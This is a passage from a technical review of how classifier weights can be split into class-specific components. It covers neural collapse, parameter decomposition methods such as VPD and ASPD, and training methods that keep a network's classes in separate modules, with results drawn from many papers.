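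These averages explain a pattern in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten class averages accounted for the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian's main part. The differences among the cross-class averages of each class accounted for a separate group of roughly 90 smaller eigenvalues.

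The cross-class averages contain information about pairs of classes that W_class lacks. However, they describe how the loss would change if the weights changed, so they are not components of the weights.

### Neural collapse

The within-class part of a layer disappears if every image of a class has the same features, and networks approach this state late in training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, and continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the features of each class concentrated around their average. The class averages, measured from the average of all the images, approached equal lengths and equal angles between them. The readout directions lined up with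 these centred averages, and the networks increasingly chose the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues called this pattern neural collapse.

The angle follows from a short calculation. Let v_1, ..., v_K be the centred averages of K classes, scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine between any two of them. Centred averages of equal length still sum to zero after scaling, so

0 = |v_1 + ... + v_K|² = K + K(K − 1)c

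and therefore c = −1/(K − 1). For three classes the cosine is −1/2, and for ten classes it is −1/9. Neither is zero, so the averages are not orthogonal. They cannot be, because K vectors that sum to zero span at most K − 1 dimensions, and there is no room there for K orthogonal ones.

How much this matters depends on K. Suppose a training image's features equal its class's v, and the readout directions are also the v's. An image of a 5 then has a logit of 1 for 5 and −1/9 for every other digit. Removing the direction for 3 from the image's features changes the logit for 5 to 0.99 and the logit for 3 to 0, so the lead of 5 over 3 falls from 1.11 to 0.99.

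| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Lead over the removed class that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° | 50% |
| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° | 89% |
| 100 | −1/99 | 90.6° | 99% |

The removal lowers the logits of the nine digits other than 3 equally, so each of these directions affects only one class, in the strict sense that allows for softmax. On an image of a 3, the removal brings every logit to zero. Complete collapse would therefore produce very clean class-specific directions in the last hidden layer.

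The drawback is that all information about resemblance is lost. A training image of a 3 would give the same logit to 8 and 1, although a 3 shares far more strokes with an 8 than with a 1.

### Averages before centring

Class averages can be orthogonal before centring. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal, but subtracting their average from each turns the first into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and gives every pair a cosine of −1/2. In a ReLU network, features are never negative, so the angle between two uncentred averages can't exceed 90 degrees. It reaches 90 degrees only if no unit is active for both classes.

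With ten classes, exact orthogonality would mean that each unit was active for at most one class, so on average at least 90% of the units would be silent for a given class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, measured the share of silent units in networks with six hidden ReLU layers. On three ten-class datasets, the share in the last hidden layer rose from 14–21% before training to 24–29% late in training. More than half of the units were silent for some classes and active for others. But a typical unit was still active on at least some images of most classes, so a direction can be specific to one class even though the units that make it up are not.

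### When the class averages are the whole layer

*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, by Garrod and Keating (2026), derives the form of the weights of several successive layers under collapse. They assume that the early part of the network is flexible enough to give each training image any features, so they treat these features as free variables. The remaining layers are linear and at least as wide as the number of classes. Training minimizes the squared error plus a sufficiently weak penalty on the squared size of the weights and the free features, and every class has the same number of images.

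At the best solution, each layer before the readout has the weights

W = s Σ_c m'_c m_c^T

where m_c is the average of class c before the layer and m'_c is its average after the layer, both scaled to length 1 and not centred. The averages are orthogonal, and the strength s is the same for every class. There is no within-class part. Each term reads the average of one class and writes the average of the same class for the next layer.

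This looks like an ideal decomposition by class, but the equal strengths create a difficulty. With two classes,

m'_1 m_1^T + m'_2 m_2^T = (m'_1 + m'_2)(m_1 + m_2)^T/2 + (m'_1 − m'_2)(m_1 − m_2)^T/2

The right-hand side has one term common to both classes and one that contrasts them. Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix, so the labelled images are needed to identify the version with one term per class. If the strengths differ, the SVD may still contain terms that contrast classes instead of terms for single classes. Saxe and colleagues showed this for deep linear networks, and *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) showed it for linear convolutional networks.

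In the same theory, each layer's Hessian has K² nonzero eigenvalues, or 100 for ten digits. Each eigenvector pairs the average of one class after the layer with the average of a class before it. The count matches Papyan's, but with squared error all 100 eigenvalues are equal. Papyan used cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax networks. Garrod and Keating show separately that this loss splits the eigenvalues into a larger and a smaller group.

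The argument is weaker for networks with ReLU layers, because earlier work had shown that the collapsed solution is not optimal. Garrod and Keating prove that their formulas hold for the best of the collapsed solutions, in which no feature is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. They also trained a convolutional network with ReLU layers at the end on MNIST, using ordinary weight decay. The expected 100 eigenvalues separated from the rest early in training, though they did not become exactly equal.

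So the theory explains Papyan's pattern well for networks that collapse, but it does not guarantee that a given network will collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. According to *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026), the geometry that a model predicts also depends on its constraints, how it treats the features and the balance of the classes.

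### How far back the collapse reaches

W_class could describe most of a network only if the class averages dominated well before the last layer. In Papyan's eight-layer networks, the class averages grew with depth relative to the variation within classes, and the centred averages became closer to orthogonal. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) reports the same tendencies in a fully connected network and two convolutional ones, on five datasets. Variation within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between classes kept improving up to the last layer.

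They also labeled each training image by the nearest class average in each layer. On MNIST and the house numbers, these labels matched the network's predictions well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, they matched only in the final layers.

CIFAR-100 was an exception in another way, since training did not noticeably reduce the variation within its classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto later found a very large reduction on the same dataset with a fully connected network of the same size, so the exception may not be general. Their measurements also suggest that training equalizes the angles less completely than it removes the variation. In the last hidden layer on MNIST, the measure of within-class variation fell from 1.25 to 0.004, while the distance from the equal-angle arrangement fell only from 0.70 to 0.27.

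*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) likewise notes that the deepest features usually come closer to collapse than intermediate ones without reaching it. In deep linear networks, how fast variation falls from layer to layer depends on the ratio of depth to width (*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, 2026). Class averages therefore explain the least in the early layers of an ordinary network, where one would expect to find detectors for strokes and edges.

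### What happens to related classes

Under collapse, all pairs of classes are alike, but this is not so early in training. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and grouped the classes into animals, artifacts and others. A standard convolutional network reached 95% of its best accuracy on these three groups after 6 epochs (passes through the training images), compared with 64 epochs for random groups of the same sizes.

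Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes in the network's features with distances in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. They interpret the decline as the features losing the relations between classes, a process that ends in collapse. The correlation depends on first mapping the features into ten dimensions with a nonlinear method, because plain distances did not show the expected separation of classes. The accuracy result does not depend on that mapping and fits the broad-to-fine learning that Saxe and colleagues derived for linear networks.

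This suggests that the class averages of a half-trained network may reveal more about shared features than those of a fully trained one. Using lower layers would probably help less, since their correlation with WordNet was lower throughout training.

Relations between classes may persist in some tasks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, the geometry of the task governs the representations. The equal-angle arrangement is also impossible if the number of classes exceeds the number of feature dimensions by more than one. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) describes the shapes that collapse then produces instead. Language models are usually in this range because they have many more tokens than dimensions.

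### One direction per class

W_class gives each class only one read direction and one write direction in each layer, which is too coarse to separate visual features. If a 3 and a 5 share the lower curve and only the 3 has the upper bulge, the term for 3 reads the curve and bulge together, and the term for 5 reads the curve again. Comparing the two class averages shows that they overlap, but not that the curve is a separate part, because several weaker strokes could produce an overlap of the same size.

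Averaging also hides variety within a class. If half of the 1s slant to the left and half to the right, their average is a blur of both, and any distinction the network makes between the two slants ends up in the within-class part. Papyan's method does not subdivide that part, and because it works with averages, it cannot show which weights the network needs for a particular image.

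## Components defined by the inputs that need them

Parameter decomposition starts from single inputs instead of class averages. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components and tries to choose them so that the network needs only a few on any one input. The components can be at any angle to one another. The method uses no class labels, so a component belongs to a class only if the network turns out to need it on images of that class and not on others.

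In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a small language model. The core contributors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

### Counting the components that an image needs

In the earlier example, the digits 3 and 5 share a lower curve, but of the two, only the 3 has an upper bulge. This example adds the digit 2, which has the bulge but not the curve. The curve raises the logits of 3 and 5 equally, and the bulge raises those of 3 and 2 equally. Each stroke is stronger in some images than in others.

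One can split the resulting weight matrix by stroke, by class or with an SVD. All three sums give the same logits, but they differ in how many components each image needs:

| Split | Image of a 3 | Image of a 5 | Image of a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component per stroke | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One component per class | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SVD | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A 5 needs two of the class components because its curve raises the logits of both 3 and 5. The SVD's terms respond to the sum and the difference of the two strokes, so both are active on nearly every image. Splitting by stroke gives a lower total than any other split of this matrix, so the shared curve stays in one component.

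This depends on which images occur. Suppose the data contained no 2s and both strokes were always equally strong in a 3. The weights could then be split so that every image needs only one component. The first component reads the bulge and writes everything that a 3 produces: two points to the logit of 3 and one each to the logits of 5 and 2. The second reads the curve minus the bulge, which is zero for a 3, and adds one point each to the logits of 3 and 5. Only 3s need the first component and only 5s need the second, and neither component is the curve. So parameter decomposition should keep a shared stroke in one component only if the strokes occur in enough different combinations.

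### APD and SPD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Each APD component was a complete set of weights for the network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the top k and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. A penalty on rank kept the components simple.

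*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD worked only on toy models. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network. Users had to choose k in advance, although the right value is usually unknown and the results were very sensitive to it. APD also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. Finally, the rank penalty shrank the components to about 90% of their correct length.

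Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. It learns to predict how much of each one can be removed on a given input, and checks these predictions by removing random amounts. In a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, SPD found one subcomponent per feature. Their directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths were within about 1% of the true lengths.

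In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model and found subcomponents of GPT-2 small for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this work covered a single layer of GPT-2 small and did not test the worst possible ablations. When Bushnaq's team trained decompositions without such a test, they could find ablations of supposedly unneeded parts that made the output worse than random.

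Two related methods rely on gradients, which describe only small changes to the weights. As Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey summarise them, Chrisman and colleagues' local loss landscape decomposition (2025) looks for low-rank components whose sparse combinations can reconstruct the gradient of a loss between the network's output and a baseline output. Matena and Raffel's non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (NPEFF) factorises each example's Fisher information matrix into a non-negative combination of components shared across examples. This matrix describes how sensitive the network's predictions are to small changes in its weights. SPD and VPD instead remove components and compare the outputs.

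### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_c^T + Δ

Each subcomponent reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. For example, VPD started with 1,024 for some 768-by-768 matrices. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to the matrix. VPD penalises the size of Δ and treats it as never needed.

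For each input, every subcomponent gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the network needs all of it. A separate network learns to predict these values from the activations. Judging by its stated dimensions, this separate network had about 540 million weights in the language-model experiment, eight times as many as the model under study.

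A predictor that large could do some of the model's work itself, by switching on exactly the right pieces for each input. The ablations are there to prevent this. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays on, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength. Training minimises the difference between the resulting probabilities and the original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical.

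Suppose a decomposition replaced the detector for the lower curve with three full copies, labelled for 3, 5 and 8, and a filler that subtracts two copies to keep the sum correct. If VPD switched off everything with g = 0, each digit's own copy would be enough. But VPD sets the other two copies and the filler to arbitrary strengths, so the curve's total effect could be anything from −1 to 3 times its proper value. The output would change, so training would not keep the copies.

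The same rule covers components that cancel each other out. If removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one alone changes it, the network needs both.

VPD chooses some values of r at random, as in SPD, and others adversarially, using an optimiser to search for the values that change the output most. Random choices alone are not enough. Suppose there are 100 unneeded subcomponents, half of which raise a logit by 0.01 and half of which lower it by the same amount. Random strengths typically shift the logit by about 0.03, while an adversary that keeps only the positive half shifts it by 0.5.

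An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict, however, because it could add up harmless interference in this way on almost any input. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of r for every input in a batch, so it has to find faults that recur. In training, its settings carry over from one batch to the next.

VPD penalises the sum of g^p over all subcomponents and inputs to keep the number of needed subcomponents low. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the penalty more like a simple count. A second penalty grows slightly faster than the number of inputs that need a subcomponent. If 100 inputs fully need one subcomponent, this penalty is 100 log₂(101), or about 666. If two subcomponents are each fully needed by 50 inputs, the total is about 567.

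The second penalty exists because a rank-one matrix can implement two unrelated computations. In some decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its input had a strongly positive overlap with v_c and another when the overlap was strongly negative.

But the penalty also discourages shared strokes, since it is larger for one curve needed by three digits than for three curves each needed by one digit. The ablations rule out identical copies, but if the curve looks slightly different in a 3, a 5 and an 8, three directions might distinguish the versions, and the penalty would then favour splitting them.

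The last step groups subcomponents, possibly from different layers, into larger components. The algorithm merges subcomponents that the network tends to need at the same time, whenever merging them shortens the overall description of which ones the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used these groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already.

### When a component belongs to one class

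VPD does not use class labels, but one can afterwards check the labels of the images that need a given component. If those images are all 3s, the component is class-specific in the sense that the network needs it only for that class. It may still affect many logits, for example by raising the logit for 3 and lowering those for 5 and 8.

A component derived from the readout direction for one class can matter mainly for inputs of another. Images of 4s, for example, activated the leading eigenvector for the digit 1 most strongly. If removing that eigenvector changed the probabilities mainly on 4s, a method based on need would assign it to 4.

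Class-specific components should appear in fully collapsed layers. For the layers in Garrod and Keating's theory, the SVD may return a common term and a contrast instead of one term per class. Each image activates both the common term and the contrast, but only one of the class terms. Favoring decompositions that use few components per image therefore selects the class terms without any labels.

Sorting components by the inputs that need them also helps decide which loadings count as zero. In the three-class example, the feature s can be described as shared by A and B or as evidence against C, but in both cases the images that need the component are the ones that contain s.

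Which components an input needs can also be ambiguous. If a network has two detectors for a 3 and either would be enough, VPD must mark at least one as needed, but the output doesn't determine which.

How often any of this happens in a trained image classifier is unknown. Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models as future work, and a brief search found no application of APD, SPD or VPD to an image classifier.

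### A basis or the whole map

In an online discussion of SPD, one reader objected that the method could decompose a weight matrix in only two ways. The reader argued that SPD finds one component per feature if the matrix carries no more features than the larger of its two dimensions. With more features than that, the reader said, SPD returns the whole matrix as a single component, because the components have to add up to the original weights.

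Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's results seemed to fit the idea that a component is defined by the inputs that need it. In one toy network, 50 hidden units approximate 100 functions, one for each input feature. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) found 100 subcomponents in the first matrix, one per feature. In the second, it found 50 that the network seemed to use together on every input, so they amounted to the whole matrix. In another network, five features pass through a two-dimensional identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. SPD split that matrix into two subcomponents, and the network needs both on almost every input.

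One of the paper's authors replied that SPD returns the whole map only if the network uses the matrix as one map. The removal test measures the network's final output, so any nonlinearity after the matrix affects the result.

For example, suppose a matrix with three outputs takes the dot product of its input with each of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An input along the first direction gives (1, −1/2, −1/2), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). Removing the second and third components doesn't change this result, so there are three usable components in a two-dimensional space, and an input along any of the three directions needs only one. Without the ReLU, each of these inputs would need all three components, and a split into two terms would be better.

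The reader then pointed out that the second matrix of a transformer's MLP layer (the part that processes each token separately) has a path to the logits with no such nonlinearity in between. The author answered that a network computing many things at once often works best when it uses this matrix as a single map, because most alternatives add a lot of noise, and that SPD should show this. They agreed that the toy network with 100 functions was a worse test than it had first seemed.

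The author seems right about the principle, but the objection is stronger for a classifier's readout matrix, where only the softmax follows. The author also expected that SPD could find more components than a matrix's larger dimension, but conceded that no toy model in the paper showed this directly. A good test would be the reader's example of a layer that stores more familiar word pairs than it has dimensions. The author expected one component per pair in that case.

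### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and used VPD to decompose 24 of its weight matrices, leaving out the embedding and readout matrices. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text.

The matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so VPD used fewer terms overall than a full SVD would. In the second layer's attention matrices, which have 768 dimensions, VPD used between 15 and 226 subcomponents. VPD can use more subcomponents than a matrix has dimensions, but it did not do so, at least in these matrices.

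| What remains of the weights | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainders | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the needed subcomponents reproduce its behaviour only roughly. Adversarial ablations did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Calling the other subcomponents "unneeded" is therefore fair for typical ablations but not for the worst ones, and any class label based on need would have the same weakness.

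Many subcomponents handled a recognisable kind of input. The model needed one on the word "it" and another on newlines and the ends of texts. But it needed two others, which together direct attention to recent words, on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. A basic edge detector in an image classifier might similarly be needed for every class, and so not be specific to any of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that the model needed when completing emoticons such as ":)". The subcomponent is part of the second MLP matrix in the model's third layer, which shows that VPD does not always return such a matrix as one indivisible map. They chose this example because few subcomponents seemed to handle emoticons. When they added the readout direction of "o" to the direction that the subcomponent writes, the model became more likely to produce ":o". A small trained adjustment to the same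 matrix had fewer side effects than this edit when it was trained on 947 examples. When it was trained on ten, it had fewer side effects close to the emoticons but more in other text.

### Feature splitting

A transcoder is a separate, wider layer trained to imitate one of a network's layers with only a few units active at a time. Larger transcoders tend to replace one general unit with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In a digit classifier, a detector for the lower curve might become separate detectors for the curve in a 3, a 5 and an 8. Units could therefore look class-specific because the transcoder is large.

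Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. The figure of 9,972 uses a different threshold. With transcoders, the number of units in use grew roughly in proportion to the transcoders' size.

Comparing the directions that units write, 57% of the units in a small transcoder for single layers had more than one close match in a large one. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, only 2.7% of the subcomponents did.

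The constant number of subcomponents in use is good evidence that VPD does not split features just because it has room to. The 2.7% is harder to interpret because VPD's subcomponents match poorly even between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Between such runs, the directions they write had an average best cosine similarity of 0.48, and the complete rank-one matrices 0.28. For transcoders trained in the usual way to imitate single layers, the figure was 0.81. We should expect few double matches when even single matches are weak.

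Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That would make it hard to say that a particular component belongs to the digit 3, since another run might divide the same weights differently.

VPD also reproduced the model better than standard transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders, like VPD, were trained on the model's final output. The best of these transcoders raised the loss less than VPD did, but only under the conditions they were trained for. For example, some had received only the original model's activations during training, and they did far worse when their inputs included errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. VPD was about equally accurate in both settings.

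### Components tied to activation features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried to make parameter decomposition work on larger models. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns features of the model's activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one rank-one weight component. The component is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. Together, the components that are on must reproduce the weight matrix's own output, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers.

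VPD requires the components to add up to the weights and the network to tolerate ablations of the inactive ones. ASPD drops both requirements. Suppose the features in the toy network with five features and a two-dimensional identity matrix point to the corners of a regular pentagon. ASPD could use one component for each feature, which reads and writes that feature's direction. An input along one feature would then activate only that feature's component, and the output would be correct. But the five components add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so activating them all would make the output 2.5 times too large. VPD's ablations rule out this solution, but the reader who objected to SPD had expected the components of such a network to add up to more than its weights.

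Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. The interpretability score comes from the intruder test, in which a language model must pick out the one text that belongs to a different component. Guessing would score 0.20. Overlap is the share of tokens that two components have in common, so lower is better.

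| Model | Interpretability: ASPD | Interpretability: VPD | Overlap: ASPD | Overlap: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were recognised no more often than chance, or barely more often. Ignoring low importance values, which had helped VPD considerably on its own language model, did not change this. When VPD was also trained to reproduce the matrix's output, its interpretability scores rose only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, and its overlap on Qwen-3-8B got worse.

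Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, applying it to one matrix at a time and using smaller networks to predict causal importance than Bushnaq and colleagues had used. Someone with more experience with the method might get better results. Still, a gap this large suggests that VPD does not scale easily to bigger models.

It is less clear that the advantage comes from ASPD's particular design. Cao and colleagues also treated an ordinary transcoder as a parameter decomposition, with its units as the components. The transcoder scored 0.60 on Qwen-3-8B, about the same as ASPD, but only 0.29 on Gemma-2-2B.

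The intruder test measures whether the inputs that activate a component share something, not whether the network needs the component on those inputs. Cao and colleagues tested the weights more directly by subtracting selected components from the matrix and measuring how selectively this affected chosen activation features. When they targeted a single feature in Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD components was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. ASPD components can therefore be useful for editing a model even though they do not add up to its weights. But even if an ASPD component were active only on images of 3s, the network might still need it for other digits.

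## What it costs to force class features apart or together

A network that uses one detector for the lower curve of the digits 3, 5 and 8 has to learn that curve only once. If each digit must have its own removable part, the network has to learn the curve separately for each. The accuracy lost by separating classes is therefore a measure of how much they share, but only a rough one, because a poor method can also lower accuracy on classes that have little in common.

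Much of the evidence comes from software engineering. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) compared a trained network, which must be retrained as a whole to add or remove a class, to a program written as one block of code. They argued for dividing networks into modules, as programmers do with code.

### Cutting up a trained network

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks. Each layer contains filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs.

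*CNN LEGO* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) looks for a route for each class through an ordinary trained classifier, using a method called feature route attribution technique (FRAT). For an image of the class, FRAT computes how the predicted probability of that class would change if each entry of a feature map increased slightly. The sum of the positive values is the map's importance, and maps above the layer's average count as critical. FRAT keeps the filters that produce the critical maps and the next layer's weights that apply to those maps, and deletes the rest. By default it works from the output back to the second convolutional layer.

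If four maps have importances of 10, 5, 1 and 0, the average is 4, so FRAT keeps the first two. Some maps almost always fall below the average, so FRAT will find a smaller route even if the network needs the maps it drops.

Hu and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained separate networks on the halves. On five classes of CIFAR-10, the original networks scored 91–96%, modules for one class scored 93–100%, and modules for three classes scored 42–81%. One more pass through the training data raised the three-class modules to 94–98.5%.

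The single-class scores probably overstate how well the modules work. They seem to count only images of the class itself, so a module that predicted that class for every image would score 100%. Joining the modules for two classes is a better test because the result has to tell the classes apart, and guessing would score 50%. Joined modules from the same network scored 94% in VGG-16, 67% in SimpleNetV1 and 50% in ResNet-50. Joined modules from two separately trained networks scored 50–51% with all three designs. Each module may well raise the output score for its own class, but the method does not put output scores from different networks on a common scale.

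Larger groups of classes did better. When Hu and colleagues joined the modules for 30 classes of CIFAR-100, two of the three designs scored slightly higher than the original network, which had to distinguish 50 classes. This may be because the routes of many classes together cover most of the network. Removing everything outside the routes seems to have shrunk VGG-16 by 23% with five classes but by 3% with fifty. The routes also overlapped more in the early layers, and accuracy tended to fall as FRAT cut further back towards the input.

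*Model LEGO* (Hu et al., 2024) presents a later version of the method that selects components by their relative contribution. The reassembled networks closely matched or surpassed the originals.

In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) build a module for one class by running training images of that class through the network and removing every unit that stays at zero or below on all of them. They note that the resulting module assigns any input to its own class, so they restore units that respond to a sample of images from the other classes. With 200 classes and 1,000 images of the chosen one, they use five images from each of the other 199. Finally, they average the output weights of all the other classes into a single "other" output and remove units that mainly contribute to it.

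Recognising a 3 includes rejecting an 8, so each module contains some of what the other classes use. Part of the overlap between modules comes from rejecting other classes and would exist even if the classes shared no features.

Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the joined modules were on average 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the original network. The average Jaccard index between a module and the whole network (the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in either) was 0.63. If each module is a subset of the network, it keeps 63% of the network on average, and any two modules of that size must share at least 26% of the network.

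Smaller modules lose more accuracy. In another version of the method, the average index was 0.50 and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. On a 200-class dataset, one network's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 21.0% when the index was 0.33, but only to 31.5% when it was 0.72.

Networks trained on easy images can be split into modules that are fairly specific to one class. In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021), modules extracted from MNIST networks distinguished their own digit from the others well but failed when tested on any other digit.

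Splitting a network into class modules can reduce accuracy more on harder images. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) tested GradSplitter, which uses gradients to search a trained network for the filters that matter to each class. They joined its modules into classifiers for many subsets of the classes. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers averaged 94.7% accuracy, against 95.2% for the intact VGG-16, but each module kept 59% of the weights, and two modules typically shared 55% of the network's weights. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 47.3%, against 78.2% for the intact network.

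### Training classes to use different filters

Ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep its classes apart. In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) followed an ordinary network through training and found that it used most of its filters on every image, whatever the class. They added a small layer beside each convolutional layer to give every filter a number from 0 to just under 1 for each image. These numbers form the image's mask. The network multiplies each filter's feature map by its number, so a filter with a zero has no effect.

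The training loss of this method, called MwT, rewards similar masks within a class and different masks between classes:

loss = classification loss + α(1 − S_within) + β S_between

S_within is the average cosine similarity between the masks of two images from the same class, and S_between is the average for two images from different classes. For example, the masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) share one filter and have a similarity of 0.5. Mask entries are never negative, so the similarity is zero only if no filter is on for both images. After training, the module for a class consists of the filters that are on for more than 90% of its images.

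Qi and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on the photographed house numbers. Average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3%. A module kept 21% of the filters on average, and two modules had a Jaccard index of 0.24. They also compared MwT with CNNSplitter, an earlier method that divides a network after training, on two networks published with that method:

| | Accuracy | Filters kept per module | Jaccard index between modules |
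|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | – | – |
| Divided after training | 89.8% | 57% | 0.58 |
| MwT | 91.5% | 15% | 0.22 |

The penalty for sharing did not work without the reward for similarity within a class, because images of the same class soon began to use different filters, which made the modules larger. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1.2 to 2.0 had little effect on accuracy or on the overlap between classes.

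These results suggest that separation lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, but MwT did much worse when Ngo and colleagues retested it. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 62.5% for VGG-16, from 72.8% to 60.0% for ResNet-18, and from 62.1% to 31.5% for MobileNet, a much smaller network. Ngo and colleagues suspect that MwT cannot handle larger datasets and that MobileNet has too few weights to learn enough features while keeping the classes separate.

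The settings may also be partly responsible. Qi and colleagues chose α and β for each network and dataset, whereas Ngo and colleagues used the default values. MobileNet averaged only 33% on house numbers, with a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs. A spread that large suggests that some runs failed to train at all, rather than that separation lowered accuracy by a similar amount in every run.

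### The same penalty applied to activity

Ngo and colleagues proposed MODA, an alternative without masks. It applies the same two similarity terms directly to each layer's activity and adds a third that penalises total activity. If the similarity terms reached their ideal values, each unit would be active for at most one class, and the class averages before centring would be orthogonal, as in the most extreme form of neural collapse.

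Over three networks and five datasets, average accuracy was 83.9% with ordinary training, 83.7% with MODA and 63.0% with MwT. MODA's result suggests that classes can be separated with almost no loss of accuracy, but the amount of separation varied widely among the results being averaged.

The overlap figures are easy to misread. Ngo and colleagues divide the weights that two modules have in common by the weights of the whole network, so small modules have a small overlap even if they are nearly identical. Dividing the overlap by the size of a module instead gives the share of a typical module that another module also contains, which is the last column here:

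| Network and images | Ordinary accuracy | MODA accuracy | Module size | Shared part of module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 91.9% | 2.7% | 52% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 70.1% | 5.9% | 58% |
| VGG-16, 100 random ImageNet classes | 85.1% | 85.6% | 8.8% | 88% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 90.9% | 8.1% | 68% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 70.8% | 22.7% | 64% |
| ResNet-18, 100 random ImageNet classes | 85.6% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 99% |

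ResNet-18 kept its accuracy on the ImageNet classes, but each of its modules was nearly the whole network. It lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100, where the modules were much smaller. But MobileNet lost only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 with modules containing 9% of its weights, about half of which were shared. A small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of separating classes unless the classes were actually separated.

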